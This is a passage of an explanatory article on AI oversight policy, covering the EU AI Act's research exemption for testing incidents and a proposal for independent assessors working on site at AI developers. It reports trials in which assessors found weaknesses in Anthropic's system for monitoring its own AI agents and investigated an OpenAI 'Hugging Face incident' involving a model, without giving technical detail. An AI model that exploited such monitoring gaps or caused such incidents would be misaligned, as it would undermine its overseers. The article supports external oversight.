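The AI Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, though some lawyers doubt it. The question matters for other companies too, because developers do most of their dangerous-capability testing before release. If all of that testing is exempt research, the EU can require developers to test their models but may have little power to punish them for doing so dangerously.

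### Should outside assessors work inside the companies?

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at GovAI, think outside testers need to work on site at AI developers. Their September 2026 proposal would give independent assessors much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own safety researchers have. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have on-site inspections.

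In the first of two trials, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the second, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so many records to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

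The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information before publication, but only on narrow grounds, and the assessors would tell readers if the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious concerns the company did not resolve would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

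Developers reasonably worry about secrecy, because assessors working in their offices could overhear information that a competitor would pay well for. But companies already take this risk with every employee, and employees can often move straight to a rival. Assessors could work on company computers under supervision and agree not to join a competitor for a period, much as some senior American bank examiners are barred for a year from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. On-site work may be safer than remote testing, because the company does not have to open sensitive systems to the internet.

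Continuous assessment is less likely to delay a release than a test just before launch, because the assessors already know the systems. Supporting their work would take up staff time, but accidents do too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of qualified assessors is a bigger practical problem, since those working inside one company are not available to test another's models.

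Concerns about reputation and legal liability are the hardest to answer. Assessors may find something embarrassing, and a court could order them to hand over their notes. While access is voluntary, a company that lets assessors in takes a risk that more secretive rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the reports the public most needs. Legally requiring all the leading developers to let assessors in would be fairer and would remove the advantage of staying out.

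The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, so it would not by itself improve tests of chemistry or manipulation, but the same access would help with those tests. An assessor inside the company could read the private questions, see how long the testers spent on elicitation, and find out whether they ran tests that were left out of the published report.
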